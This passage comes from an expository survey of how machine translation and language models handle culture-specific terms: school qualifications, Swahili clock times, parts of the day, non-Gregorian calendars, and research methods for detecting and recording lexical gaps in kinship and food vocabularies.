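Pietrzak concludes that the errors were fairly few, mostly not serious, and only occasionally misleading, though all three systems needed a human editor. That seems fair for these phrases, but 14 phrases judged by one specialist can't give a reliable error rate. The only mark among them was for behaviour ("exemplary"), and all three systems translated it correctly. The test included no year numbers, so it didn't cover two of the three problems in the sentence about Jonas.

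### University course descriptions

Scansani, Bentivogli and colleagues (2019) built a larger test, *MAGMATic*, from 2,056 sentences in Italian universities' course and degree descriptions, paired with the universities' own English versions. They marked 7,517 terms in the English and checked whether machine translations of the Italian contained the same terms. These included education terms such as *module*, *lecturer* and *written test*, and subject terms from fields such as chemistry and physics.

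| Google Translate, February 2019 | Education terms | Subject terms |
|---|---|---|
| All terms | 55.6% | 66.8% |
| Single words | 66.3% | 79.8% |
| Terms of two or more words | 36.8% | 54.9% |

*Lecturer* is harder to translate than *cholinesterase* because scientific terms are much the same across countries, while university terms vary. The scoring also makes education terms look harder than they are. A translation got credit only if it used the exact term in the university's English version, so a system that wrote *oral exam* where the university had written *oral examination*, or vice versa, got no credit for a good translation. Both were among the five most common multiword education terms.

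Scansani and colleagues also tested ModernMT, a commercial system that can adapt to a customer's earlier translations. After it received about 40,000 sentence pairs from the same four universities, its score on education terms rose from 53.3 to 59.3 percent. Some of that gain may come from learning the universities' preferred wording. The test is nearly eight years old, so its scores are mainly useful for comparing the two kinds of term.

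### What models know about schools

Tests of language models have mostly covered everyday school life. For *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) wrote 500 questions about daily life and had people in 16 countries and regions answer them. Eighty-four were about education, including one on which language schools teach besides English. All five British respondents mentioned French, and four of the five South Koreans mentioned Japanese.

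*BLEnD* found that the 16 models it tested generally did better on education and work than on food and holidays, and the difference between topics was statistically significant. Myung and colleagues suggest that food and leisure are harder because they are more subjective. Governments and encyclopedias also describe school systems at length, which may help the models.

This doesn't mean that models translate school words better than food words. *BLEnD* asks the same questions about every country, so it leaves out questions that could apply to only one, including those with country-specific names. A question about the *Abitur* would probably have been removed. *BLEnD* therefore tests whether a model knows which languages British pupils learn, but hardly tests whether it can explain a British qualification to a Korean employer.

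*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) added 17 combinations of language and place to the test, including Irish in Ireland and Tamil in Sri Lanka. On the new questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 59.5 percent when it had to write a short answer and 92.7 percent when it could choose from four options. For questions about Ireland, it got 60 percent of the short answers right in English and 41 percent in Irish. The main results are broken down by language and place, so they don't show whether education is still one of the easier topics.

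The written answers may be better than their scores, because the program accepted only words that matched the human answers. When one participating team had people check its Persian answers, they rated the system 18 percentage points higher than the program did. Scores on the older questions may instead be too high. Some systems got perfect scores on the questions about China, and Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that newer models had trained on the material published in 2024.

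*Measuring the Professional Educational Competence of Foundation Models* (2026) comes closer to testing knowledge of school systems. It tests the professional knowledge expected of teachers, and specialists sorted the models' mistakes into eight types, including misunderstanding the educational system. That type and three others related to teaching made up 17.3 percent of the errors of a small model that runs on a single chip and 52.0 percent of the errors of a leading model. The leading model's share was larger because it made almost no errors of recall and perception, so the difference doesn't mean that it knew less about teaching. The combined figures don't show how many of the errors were about school systems.

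A model can get the facts right and still use the wrong country's words. In *BLEnD*, reviewers of a sample of GPT-4's wrong answers marked 18 percent of those about North Korea as unnatural because the wording was used only in South Korea. Those answers covered all topics, but the same mistake could easily happen with school terms, since the leaving examination is called the *Abitur* in Germany and the *Matura* in Austria.

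ChatGPT translated *liceum* as *Lyzeum* on one of Pietrzak's certificates and as part of *Abendgymnasium* on another. Either word might be defensible alone, but an employer who received both certificates would think they came from different types of school. A quiz about Polish education would not reveal this problem, because the model could describe a *liceum* correctly and still give it two German names.

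## Clock times, parts of the day and calendars

An hour of the day can mislead when translated literally. In Swahili, *saa mbili asubuhi* literally means "hour two in the morning" but refers to 8 a.m., because Swahili speakers commonly count the hours from about dawn. The first hour, *saa moja*, is 7 a.m. Amharic speakers in Ethiopia count the same way.

### Six hours out

The Swahili clock runs for twelve hours from 6 a.m. and starts again at 6 p.m. A translator adds the Swahili number to 6 a.m. or 6 p.m., depending on the part of the day.

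| Swahili | Literal meaning | Calculation | Actual time | What the literal version suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *saa mbili asubuhi* | hour two in the morning | 6 a.m. + 2 hours | 8 a.m. | 2 a.m., six hours too early |
| *saa nne usiku* | hour four at night | 6 p.m. + 4 hours | 10 p.m. | 4 a.m., six hours too late |

The Swahili number for an hour is directly opposite the Western one on a clock face, so a literal translation is always six hours off. The mistake is easy to miss because the number matches the original. A routine check that every number in the original also appears in the translation would pass the wrong translation, "two o'clock", and flag the correct one, "eight o'clock".

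Converting every clock time automatically would also be wrong. East Africans who speak both languages generally switch clocks when they switch languages, so for the same hour they say "eight o'clock" in English and *saa mbili* in Swahili. In Rwanda, people use the dawn-based clock in spoken Kinyarwanda but the 24-hour clock in formal writing, so a printed 14:05 needs no conversion.

In everyday use, Swahili clock time is offset by six hours all year, although its hours are described as "counted from sunrise". Day length changes little near the equator, so the hours still roughly match the time since sunrise. Jewish religious law divides daylight into twelve equal hours, so at Mediterranean latitudes an hour lasts about 45 minutes in midwinter and 75 in midsummer. A translator therefore needs the date and place to convert "the third hour" in a rabbinic text to clock time, but not to convert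 *saa tatu* ("hour three").

### Questions about the Swahili clock

In *Empowering Cross-lingual Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with Typological Features*, Hlavnova and Ruder (2023) tested five language models on short Swahili questions about clock times. In one question, Sadiki eats at *saa nne usiku* (10 p.m.) and drives three hours later. The correct time for the drive is *saa saba usiku*, "hour seven at night", or 1 a.m. Google's PaLM-L answered *saa moja usiku*, "hour one at night", which is 7 p.m.

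This question requires no knowledge of the Western clock, because four plus three is seven. PaLM-L's answer would make sense if the model had converted "hour four" to 10 p.m., added three hours to get 1 a.m., and written "hour one" without converting back. That would be a more specific mistake than bad arithmetic, but one example can't establish it.

The same study tested simple addition in Swahili, which helps in reading the clock scores.

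| Model | Swahili clock questions | Swahili addition |
|---|---|---|
| mT5-XXL | 0% | 0.1% |
| PaLM-S | 0% | 0% |
| PaLM-M | 0% | 2.8% |
| PaLM-L | 13.6% | 47.3% |
| PaLM 2 | 69.0% | 94.5% |

The three models that scored zero could hardly add in Swahili at all, so their scores don't show whether clock times were a problem. PaLM-L and PaLM 2 did much worse on clock times than on addition, so the clock times probably caused some of their errors. But a model could answer the question about Sadiki correctly without knowing that "hour four" means 10 p.m., so even PaLM 2's score doesn't show that it would have translated the time correctly. All five models are long out of date, and none was trained to follow instructions.

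Newer models have had trouble with clock times in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, for a different reason. Gaim and Tesfamariam (2026), in *Tigrinya Number Verbalization*, asked six models to write numbers in words. None got more than three of the ten clock times right. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best overall score, 65 percent, but got only two of the clock times right. The test checked wording and did not involve the six-hour offset, so 3:30 becomes "hour three and thirty", with a suffix for "and" on both numbers. An answer missing either suffix was marked wrong, though a listener would presumably still have understood the time.

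### When evening begins

Words for parts of the day cause smaller errors, but these are harder to settle because speakers disagree about which hours the words cover. *Grounding the Semantics of Part-of-Day Nouns Worldwide using Twitter* (Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2018) compares the times at which people posted greetings. People in the United States switched from *good afternoon* to *good evening* at about 4:30 p.m. In Spain, the morning greeting lasted until about 2 p.m., and *tarde*, which covers both afternoon and evening, lasted until 9 p.m. *Las ocho de la tarde* therefore translates literally as "eight in the afternoon", but an English speaker would say "eight in the evening".

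However, greetings don't always show the time of day. French speakers in Canada said *bonjour* all day. Portuguese speakers can use *boa noite* when they arrive or leave, so it may mean "good evening" or "good night" at the same hour.

In *Good Night at 4 pm?!*, Shwartz (2022) surveyed 349 workers online in the United States, India, Brazil and Italy about when morning, noon, afternoon, evening and night start and end. They largely agreed about morning and noon but differed more about afternoon and evening. The average start of night was 6:59 p.m. in the United States, 6:22 p.m. in Italy, 4:49 p.m. in India and 3:16 p.m. in Brazil.

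Shwartz attributes the Brazilian figure to the Portuguese word *noite*, which covers both evening and night, and to the quick nightfall in the tropics. That can't be the whole explanation, because it isn't dark anywhere in Brazil at 3:16 p.m. The averaging may also have made the figure too early. If 85 of 100 people say night starts at 18:00 and the other 15 say 00:00, the plain average is 15:18, a time none of them chose. Shwartz compares the Indian figure with predictions for Hindi, but only 16 percent of the Indian workers were native Hindi speakers.

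Shwartz also tried to work out the hours automatically for 27 languages, mainly by finding clock times near words such as *evening* in Wikipedia. This method was 90 percent accurate for Italian but only 65 percent for Portuguese when compared with the survey minute by minute. For Finnish it predicted a night of 20 hours, because 82 percent of the Finnish examples involved the word for night. It also wrongly counted some Bible verses as clock times.

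In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) test whether chatbots adjust these words to the user. They wrote 720 English conversations that end with a picture and a question about the time of day, varying only details that pointed to one of ten countries, such as the name of a shop. The models' answers differed more between countries as these details accumulated.

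The changes were infrequent, though. When the user only added "I am from" and a country, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite changed its answer 8.6 percent of the time, Gemma 4 31B 7.3 percent and Qwen3-VL-32B 2.6 percent. These figures also cover questions about quantity words such as *few*. A low figure isn't necessarily a failure, because a picture taken at 9 a.m. probably shows morning in all ten countries. The study had no correct answers for these questions, so it can't show whether the changes were improvements. Some may have had nothing to do with culture, since almost any change to a prompt can alter an answer.

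### One day in four calendars

Dates have exact answers, but the calculation can be long. The first day of the year 2000 has these names in four calendars:

| Calendar | Date | When its year begins |
|---|---|---|
| Gregorian | 1 January 2000 | 1 January |
| Ethiopian | 22 Tahsas 1992 | 11 or 12 September |
| Iranian | 11 Dey 1378 | around 21 March |
| Islamic | 24 Ramadan 1420 | about 11 days earlier each Gregorian year |

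The Ethiopian year 1992 began on 12 September 1999, so 1 January 2000 was its 112th day. Ethiopian months have 30 days, apart from a short thirteenth month at the end. The first three months total 90 days, so 1 January was the 22nd day of the fourth month, Tahsas.

The Iranian year began on 21 March 1999, so 1 January 2000 was its 287th day. The first six months have 31 days each and the next three have 30, for a total of 276 days, so the date was the 11th of Dey, the tenth month.

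The Islamic date can't be calculated with a sum like this, because the months follow the moon and last 29 or 30 days. The date in the table comes from Saudi Arabia's official calendar and may differ by a day in countries that rely on local sightings of the moon. *Fanar-Sadiq* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about Islam. It uses a rule-based converter for the Saudi calendar and warns users about this difference, which seems better than giving one exact date for a festival without a warning.

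A system that copies the year 1992 unchanged from an Ethiopian birth certificate into an English form makes the person appear about eight years older. Month names can also mislead. Gaim and Tesfamariam give *tahsas* as the Tigrinya name for December, following Eritrean usage, but in the Ethiopian calendar Tahsas begins around 10 December. "Tahsas 25" is therefore Christmas Day in the Eritrean usage but usually 3 January in the Ethiopian calendar.

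### Tests of calendar conversion

*SPAN* (Miao, Fu and Wei, 2025) tests conversion between the Gregorian calendar and five others: the Islamic, Iranian, Hebrew, Chinese lunar and Indian national calendars. A typical question gives today's date in one calendar and asks for the date some days or weeks later in another. Other questions ask about festivals. The 37,380 questions are set on dates from 1960 to 2060.

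| System | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Six language models without tools | 34.5% |
| GPT-4o with web search | 43.7% |
| OpenAI o1, a reasoning model | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o with a conversion tool | 95.3% |

With the tool, GPT-4o wrote and ran a short program that called a conversion function, then used the result. Web search hardly helped, perhaps because few web pages list the Hebrew date three weeks after a particular day in 2045.

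The function GPT-4o used as a tool also produced the official answers, so the 95.3 percent score measures how well GPT-4o used the function, and an error in the function itself would have gone unnoticed. An example in the documentation puts Chinese New Year on the 29th day of the first lunar month, although it is by definition the first day, but this may be only a mistake in the documentation.

The scores without tools may be too high. About half of the question templates are for yes-or-no questions, and the correct answer to every one of those questions was "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would have got them all right. On average, the six models scored 19 percentage points higher on these questions than on questions that required a date.

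All six models did better converting from the Gregorian calendar than converting to it, by 4 to 17 points. Miao, Fu and Wei suggest that this is because training text more often starts from a Gregorian date. That is plausible, but they didn't count how often it does. Their main results give accuracy by model and direction, not by calendar, so they don't show whether Islamic dates were harder than Iranian ones. They didn't include the Ethiopian calendar. The models date from early 2025 or before, and o1's lead suggests that later reasoning models would do considerably better, even without a tool.

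*What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026) examines how models split dates into pieces of text. Its 15,000 questions cover date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events in five languages, and some use Islamic or Chinese lunar dates. Gemma 3 keeps the English word *October* whole but breaks Hausa *Oktoba* into three pieces. In languages with little training text, such as Hausa, accuracy tended to be lower when dates were split into more pieces. In languages with plenty of text, splitting mattered less, and the best predictor of accuracy was whether the model's internal representations placed the years in order along a line.

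GPT-4o scored 71.3 percent in Arabic, 70.0 in German, 66.0 in Chinese, 54.3 in English and 51.7 in Hausa. The low English score is surprising, since a much smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, scored 63.7 percent in English. These figures don't fit the idea that models handle time best in English. Most of the dates were Gregorian in every language, so the scores don't measure calendar skills alone.

### Arithmetic failures and wrong defaults

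Japanese dates make it possible to separate errors in calendar conversion from errors in date arithmetic. Japan numbers its years within eras, which change with the emperor. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?*, found that GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and five models built for Japanese converted Gregorian years into Japanese ones almost perfectly. The same models did worse when a calculation crossed from one era to the next. Ten years after September of Heisei 27 is September of Reiwa 7, because the Heisei era ended in its 31st year. Several models produced impossible years such as "Heisei 37", an arithmetic error in which the model used the right calendar and added ten but didn't change the era.

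In another test, models had to give the birth years of well-known Japanese people. Every model did better in Gregorian years than in Japanese ones, and some of the Japanese models answered in Gregorian years even after three examples that used Japanese years. Because these models could convert years well, this looks like a wrong default rather than a lack of knowledge, meaning that a system falls back on one culture's convention when the user needs another.

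Sasaki and colleagues also counted how often the expressions appeared in the training text of the one model whose text was public, which nobody had done for words for brothers or rice. The model's accuracy on calculations across eras had a correlation of 0.996 with how often years of the later era appeared in that text, but this figure rests on only four changes of era.

Neither kind of error involves a missing word. Of the cases in this section, only the parts of the day include lexical gaps.

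| Error | Lexical gap? | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| *noite* becomes "night" at 7 p.m. | yes, in Portuguese, which has no separate everyday word for evening | the system has to choose between two narrower English words |
| *saa mbili asubuhi* becomes "two in the morning" | no | the count starts at a different hour |
| an Ethiopian "Tahsas 25" becomes 25 December | no | one month name refers to different days |
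| "Heisei 37" | no | arithmetic |
| a Gregorian birth year where the examples are Japanese | no | a wrong default |

English, too, arguably lacks a word for the hours between midnight and dawn, which Spanish and Portuguese speakers call *madrugada*. Survey workers in several countries told Shwartz that the five English words didn't cover this period. English speakers can say *the small hours*, so this is a gap only if fixed expressions don't count.

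The clock and month errors in the table are cases of shifted reference, where both languages have a word but the two words refer to different hours or days. They can also come from a wrong default, if the system treats all times as counted from midnight or all dates as Gregorian. A bad translation alone doesn't show whether the system lacked the information or failed to use it. The simplest check is to ask the system directly what time *saa mbili asubuhi* is.

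Miao, Zhu and Shwartz ran a similar check with units of measurement, which have correct answers. Given one clue, such as a local shop, the best models could name the user's country about 80 percent of the time, but they answered in that country's units much less often. Instructing the larger models to work out the user's background before answering closed most of the gap, so their main problem was using information they already had.

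The defaults in that study came from more than one culture. When the conversation contained no clue to the user's country, most models either declined to name one or guessed the United States. They mostly gave prices in dollars, but temperatures and distances in metric units, which Americans don't normally use.

Rules can correct a default if the system has the right context. *Temporal Expressions in Japanese-to-English Machine Translation* describes a system for stock market reports, in which Japanese writers give the day of the month and English writers give the day of the week. The system used the date at the top of each report to turn "the 12th and 13th" into "Tuesday and Wednesday". Translating a Swahili clock time requires even less context, since the phrase itself usually includes the part of the day.

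Ethiopian dates are harder to interpret when the text doesn't name the calendar. The annotation guide for *INJONGO* (2025), a dataset for training and testing digital assistants in 16 African languages, explains January and October as months of the Gregorian calendar. Annotators could still correctly label "Tahsas 25" as a date, but an assistant would have to identify which calendar the user meant before setting a reminder for that day.

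## How missing words are found and recorded

Recording a lexical gap is harder than recording a word, because one good example from a native speaker shows that a word exists, but failing to find a word is only weak evidence that the language lacks it.

To find missing words, researchers have inferred gaps from linguists' records, asked volunteers to compare vocabularies, looked for signs of gaps in machine translations, and measured how closely words from two languages match inside a language model.

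### Inferring gaps from linguists' records

Khishigsuren and colleagues built most of their 699-language kinship database without consulting speakers. To list the concepts, they first used a program to combine the attributes from Murdock's survey, such as relative age and the speaker's sex, in every possible way. They then kept only the 198 combinations for which they had evidence from some language. One is a father's brother's daughter when the speaker is a woman, for which Aleut has the word *agiitudaxtanax*.

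Murdock's data supplied 26,850 of the 37,370 gaps, although they contain only patterns, not words. Javanese, for instance, belongs to a group of languages with terms for an elder brother, an elder sister and a younger sibling, so "younger brother" must be a gap. A strict reading of the pattern also makes "sibling" a gap, but Javanese has the word *sedulur* for it, so gaps inferred from the old surveys can be wrong.

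Wiktionary provided most of the database's 1,911 words, and the researchers used a simple rule to infer gaps from them. A concept is a gap if neither it nor the next broader concept has a word. English uncles show how this works:

1. Wiktionary has *uncle*, so "parent's brother" is not a gap.
2. "Father's brother" is one step narrower. English speakers might have a fixed expression for it, such as *paternal uncle*, so the researchers leave it undecided.
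3. "Father's elder brother" is two steps narrower. Wiktionary has no word for it or for "father's brother", so it counts as a gap.

A second rule applies to languages whose kinship terms are known not to depend on the speaker's own sex or age. In those languages, every concept that specifies such a detail counts as a gap.

Native speakers and language experts checked the results in eight languages. They rejected three of the 1,059 inferred gaps, so precision, the share of recorded gaps that are real, was 99.7 percent. One error occurred because Wiktionary lacked the Hungarian word for "grandparent". The other two were in Mongolian. Wiktionary had only *üyeel*, "cousin", so the rule recorded much narrower cousin concepts as gaps, but Mongolian speakers commonly say *üyeel akh* for an elder male cousin and *üyeel egch* for an elder female one. The speakers also found 185 gaps that the rules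 had left undecided, so recall, the share of real gaps that the rules found, was 85.1 percent.

These are very good scores, but they apply only to gaps inferred from Wiktionary. The researchers assumed that Murdock's data were reliable and did not have speakers check them. They could compare the two sources on only 772 gaps, about 2 percent of the database. Agreement on those gaps was high, at 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, though it was lower, at 0.75, for uncles and aunts.

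The database includes 699 languages, but it records cousin terms, or their absence, for only 60 of them, because the data taken from Murdock did not cover cousins, nephews or nieces. The method also fails where Wiktionary has almost nothing. Wiktionary had one usable kinship word in Kannada and three in Malayalam, two South Indian languages with tens of millions of speakers each. Speakers supplied 63 and 60 more, respectively.

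English alone has 154 recorded gaps, mostly because the list includes distinctions that English speakers seldom need to make.

### Asking speakers of ten dialects and languages

Khalilia and colleagues used much the same list of concepts but asked people to fill it in. They covered seven Arabic dialects and three languages of Indonesia: Indonesian, Javanese and Banjarese, a language of southern Borneo. One native speaker of each received a spreadsheet of 184 concepts and, for each concept, entered a word or marked a gap. Contributors could consult dictionaries and count Google results. A second person then reviewed the answers and sent doubtful ones back.

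On average, reviewers accepted 95 percent of the Arabic words and 97 percent of the Arabic gaps. Algerian had the worst result for words, with four of 28 wrong. The Algerian contributor had also marked "elder sister" as a gap, but the reviewer found a word for it in a dictionary and in Algerian television films. The researchers attribute such mistakes to contributors misunderstanding the definitions, which they had received in standard Arabic and English.

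The final data contain 1,619 gaps on the original list. Contributors also supplied 22 concepts that the list lacked. All seven Arabic dialects have a term for a "breastfeeding brother", a man nursed by the same woman as the speaker. Banjarese has *julak* for a parent's eldest sibling and *gulu* for the second eldest. The list distinguished only elder from younger, so no rule applied to it could have produced *gulu*. Any method that starts from a fixed list can miss such concepts, however accurately people fill it in.

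The study also shows that a database with a single Arabic entry would be wrong for some speakers. Speakers of Gulf Arabic have a term for a mother's elder brother, while Moroccan, Palestinian and Syrian speakers use their general word for a mother's brother. Egyptian Arabic had words for 51 of the concepts, including the new ones, and Gulf Arabic had words for 38 of those 51.

### Comparing food words with volunteers

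Nobody has surveyed the world's food words as Murdock surveyed kinship terms. Khalilia, Otterbacher and colleagues (2024), in *Crowdsourcing Lexical Diversity*, therefore compared vocabularies directly, using a website called LingoGap. Each worker was a native speaker of the target language who also knew the source language well. An Arabic speaker who saw *banana* and its English definition answered up to three questions:

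1. Does Arabic have a word with this meaning? If not, the website records a gap.
2. If so, which word on the Arabic list is it?
3. If the word is not on the list, what is it, and what is its definition?

The researchers then reversed the direction, leaving out Arabic words that already had an English match. Both directions are needed because each finds gaps in only one of the languages.

| From | To | Words on the source list | Equivalents found | Gaps in the target language |
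|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Arabic | 2,364 | 832 | 1,532 |
| Arabic | English | 906 | 298 | 608 |
| Indonesian | Banjarese | 1,448 | 507 | 750 |
| Banjarese | Indonesian | 330 | 98 | 201 |

The totals are 2,140 gaps for English and Arabic and 951 for Indonesian and Banjarese. In the last two rows, the equivalents and gaps don't add up to the number of source words. The paper gives no reason, but workers could answer "I don't know".

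Thirty-six volunteers did the work in groups of three. They had to pass a short test first, and each batch of 35 English or Arabic words contained three extra questions to check their attention. The researchers discarded answers that came suspiciously fast. In the English-to-Arabic comparison, 19 answers took 3 to 6 seconds, compared with an average of 80 to 120.

They also measured how far the members of a group agreed and required a score of at least 0.7, where 1 again means perfect agreement. Two batches scored lower. After some workers were replaced, agreement in these batches rose from 0.59 to 0.89 and from 0.62 to 0.82. A bilingual expert then reviewed every answer that workers disagreed on. For example, some volunteers thought Indonesian had no equivalent of Banjarese *rabuk*, a preparation of ground meat, but the expert supplied *abon*.

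These checks should catch careless workers but are less likely to catch mistakes that workers share. Replacing a person who disagrees raises the agreement score even if that person was right. Three people can also all forget the same word, and the expert saw only a sample of the unanimous answers. Khalilia and colleagues don't report precision or recall, so nobody knows how many of the 3,091 gaps are false.

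"Gap" also has a looser meaning here than in the kinship work. The instructions gave *ham sandwich* as an example of a gap in Arabic, because many Arabic speakers don't eat ham. That explains why few people need an Arabic name for it, but the English *ham sandwich* is itself little more than a description. The researchers also treated the borrowed word *kibbeh*, a dish of ground meat and crushed wheat or rice, as missing from English, although some English dictionaries list it. A stricter definition would probably remove a fair number of entries.

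Their measure of similarity makes the two food vocabularies look further apart than they are. They found 1,130 shared meanings among 2,413 English and 1,707 Arabic words, and divided:

1,130 / (2,413 + 1,707) = 27.4%.

Two identical vocabularies would score only 50 percent on this formula, because each shared word counts once in the numerator and twice in the denominator. The earlier study of Arabic dialects instead divided the number of shared words by the size of the larger vocabulary. For English and Arabic food words, that method gives 1,130 / 2,413, or 46.8 percent.

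Three workers each spent about an hour on every batch, so the 94 English and Arabic batches took roughly 280 hours, not counting trials, repeats or the expert's time. The workers were unpaid, and the researchers had to pause for exams and holidays. One batch was delayed by two weeks because a volunteer had just given birth.

To test whether a language model could find missing words, the researchers gave GPT-4 fifty words in each translation direction, along with the full list of words in the other language. Experts judged 42 percent of its answers correct from English to Arabic, 18 percent from Arabic to English, 8 percent from Indonesian to Banjarese and 40 percent from Banjarese to Indonesian. When the other language had no equivalent word, GPT-4 tended to give a literal translation or a wrong word instead of reporting a gap.

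Some of GPT-4's errors had nothing to do with gaps. It translated the Banjarese word *janar* (turmeric) as *jahe*, the Indonesian word for ginger, even though Indonesian has an everyday word for turmeric, *kunyit*. Asking it about fifty words at once may also have made the task harder. The test gave good reason to be cautious about using GPT-4 in this way in 2024, but it doesn't show how well current models would do.

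### Looking for signs of gaps in translations

When Google Translate turns both Spanish *prima* and *primo* into *cousin*, it loses the cousin's sex. Li and colleagues treat this loss as evidence that English has no word for either concept. For each concept, their method, which needs no volunteers, starts with a word from some language and checks that the word has only that kinship meaning. It then attaches a definition to give the translation system some context. Google Translate turns *aunt: a parent's sister* into *tante: la sœur d'un parent*, and the program takes the part before the colon, *tante*, as the possible French word. It then applies four filters.

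1. If the candidate has more than one word, the program records a gap.
2. If two opposite concepts have the same candidate, as with male and female cousins in English, it records both as gaps.
3. It translates the candidate back. Chinese *dìdi*, "younger brother", becomes *brother* in English and then *xiōngdì*, "brother", in Chinese. The original word has not returned, so "younger brother" is a gap in English.
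4. If a broad concept and a narrower one have the same candidate, the program keeps the candidate for only one of them.

The last filter is based on the assumption that a language doesn't use one word for both a broad and a narrow concept. This is often true, but Spanish *padre* is an exception.

The researchers tested the method on 71 kinship concepts in ten languages, with the kinship database as the answer key. They compared it with the large multilingual dictionary BabelNet, ChatGPT, and the strategy of calling every concept a gap.

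| Method | Gap detection (F-score) | Correct word or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Translation and filters | 86.5 | 85.1% |
| BabelNet | 83.8 | 80.3% |
| Calling everything a gap | 78.5 | 77.9% |
| ChatGPT | 45.6 | 29.6% |

An F-score combines precision and recall, and 100 is perfect. Calling everything a gap scores well because most of the concepts are gaps in most languages. Its published F-score even looks too low. If 77.9 percent of the items are gaps, this strategy has a precision of 77.9 percent and a recall of 100 percent, which would give an F-score of about 87, slightly better than the researchers' own method. The two columns may use different sets of items, but the published figures leave it unclear how much the filters help detect gaps. The method's advantage in finding words is more convincing, since calling everything a gap never produces a word.

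ChatGPT did badly mainly because it gave a word when it should have reported a gap, or gave a word whose meaning was too narrow. When asked for "male cousin" in Chinese, it answered *tángxiōng*, which means only an older male cousin who is the son of one's father's brother. These results come from one prompt with a model from 2024 or earlier.

The method depends on good machine translation, so it works best for the languages that need it least. It scored over 98 for gaps in Spanish and German but only 59.7 in Hindi, where simply labelling everything a gap scored 70.5. In Hungarian, BabelNet did better than the method. Li and colleagues also had to leave out 53 concepts because the few languages with words for them included Malayalam and Kannada, for which they considered machine translation too poor.

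The program was not always wrong when it disagreed with the answer key. For "sibling", it proposed the Polish word *rodzeństwo*, which the kinship database lacked, and the researchers count this as a correction to the database. A Polish speaker might object that *rodzeństwo* normally refers to siblings as a group rather than to one brother or sister, so a translator would still have trouble with "my sibling is ill".

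### Measuring how closely words match

Emotions don't fit neatly into a hierarchy the way kinship concepts do. Psychologists disagree, for example, on whether being devastated is a kind of sadness. Jung and colleagues therefore developed a method that needs only a list of words in each language.

A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with similar meanings tend to have similar numbers. If a Korean word has an English equivalent, some English word should lie close to it. If it has none, its nearest English neighbour should be further away. The researchers put each emotion adjective into the sentence "I am X", or its Korean counterpart, and extracted the embeddings from models trained on Korean and English. They tried many combinations of models and settings. Words with no equivalent tended to be further from their nearest neighbours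 in the other language in 94 percent of the combinations for Korean words and 97 percent for English ones.

They then trained a simple classifier to estimate the probability that each word was a gap, and flagged every word that scored at least 50 percent. The classifier found 18 of the 19 Korean words that have no single-word English equivalent, and 26 of the 27 English words that have no single-word Korean equivalent. It missed *lovesick* in English and *gigomanjanghada* in Korean. The Korean word has two meanings, "be enraged" and "be in one's glory", and only one of them is a gap.

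The classifier also flagged ordinary words that do have equivalents. Jung and colleagues describe its precision as moderate and show it on a graph. They don't give the number of false alarms, but another of their scores implies a minimum. The gap word received the higher probability in 81 percent of all possible pairs of a Korean gap word and a translatable Korean word, and the translatable word did in the other 19 percent. The one gap word the classifier missed can account for at most 1 in 19 of all pairs, or about 5 percent. That leaves at least about 14 percent of all pairs in which a translatable word scored higher than a flagged gap word, so the translatable word must have been flagged too.

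By this calculation, if both scores come from the same predictions, at least 30 of the 209 translatable Korean words and at least 49 of the 235 translatable English words were wrongly flagged as gaps. In that case, at most about 38 percent of the flagged Korean words and 35 percent of the flagged English words were real gaps.

That is acceptable for a first search, because checking a shortlist is quicker than checking every word. It would be a poor basis for adding gaps to a dictionary automatically. The high number of gaps found may also be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose one of the classifier's settings after comparing results on these same words. With other settings, it found as few as 11 of the Korean words and 19 of the English ones.

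### Choosing a method

The headline scores cannot show which method is best, because the studies used different languages, subjects and definitions. Li and colleagues looked for single words, as did Jung and colleagues, while Khishigsuren and colleagues also accepted fixed expressions. The practical differences between the methods are easier to compare.

| Method | What it needs | Work left for speakers | Typical mistake |
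|---|---|---|---|
| Linguists' records | a thorough earlier survey | checking a sample | a word missing from the source becomes a gap |
| Volunteers | bilingual speakers and two word lists | nearly all of it | everyone in a group forgets a word |
| Translation | good machine translation and a hierarchy of concepts | checking the results | a bad translation looks like a gap |
| Embeddings | a model that handles both languages well | checking every flagged word | a translatable word looks like a gap |

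For Korean and English, it makes sense to have a program produce a shortlist and let speakers decide. For a language such as Banjarese, researchers may have to ask speakers from the start. The LingoGap team could not find a good Banjarese dictionary or any Banjarese language model, so it had to assemble a word list from Wiktionary, Wikipedia and a collection of web text before the volunteers could begin.

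A survey of school terms could reuse the volunteers' three questions, but it would also have to record the country and date for each term, since a school reform can change what a word means.

### How the UKC stores words and gaps

The Universal Knowledge Core keeps concepts separate from words. Its upper layer contains shared concepts, arranged from broad to narrow. In the lower layer, each language has its own list, which connects words to the shared concepts and marks known gaps. A search for "father's elder brother" can therefore return a word, as in Northern Sami; a recorded gap, as in English; or nothing, if nobody has checked the language. Most multilingual dictionaries don't distinguish the last two.

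A language's list can also include local concepts that have no place in the upper layer. According to Khalilia and colleagues, a local concept can move up once there is evidence that at least two languages share it. This lets compilers record a word without first deciding where it belongs in a worldwide hierarchy. Khalilia and colleagues don't seem to apply the rule strictly, however. They added "bread and meat", their definition of the Arabic expression *al-aḥmarān* (literally "the two red ones"), to the shared food concepts, but mention no other language with a word for it.

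Older databases had no good way to record that a language lacks a word for a concept. Khalilia and colleagues found that the Arabic WordNet equates English *uncle* with a word for a father's brother, and that a database for Indonesian and Malay equates *sister* with *kakak*, which means an elder sibling of either sex. In the UKC, a compiler can mark *uncle* as a gap in Arabic and link the Arabic word to the narrower concept of a father's brother.

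The database's English origins affect some subjects much more than others. Its shared kinship concepts, about 200 in all, come from the worldwide survey data, so English has no special position there. The food section has also gained concepts that have no English word. For example, Zuni and Hopi each have a word for "boiled fresh corn", which is marked as a gap in English, though *corn on the cob* comes close.

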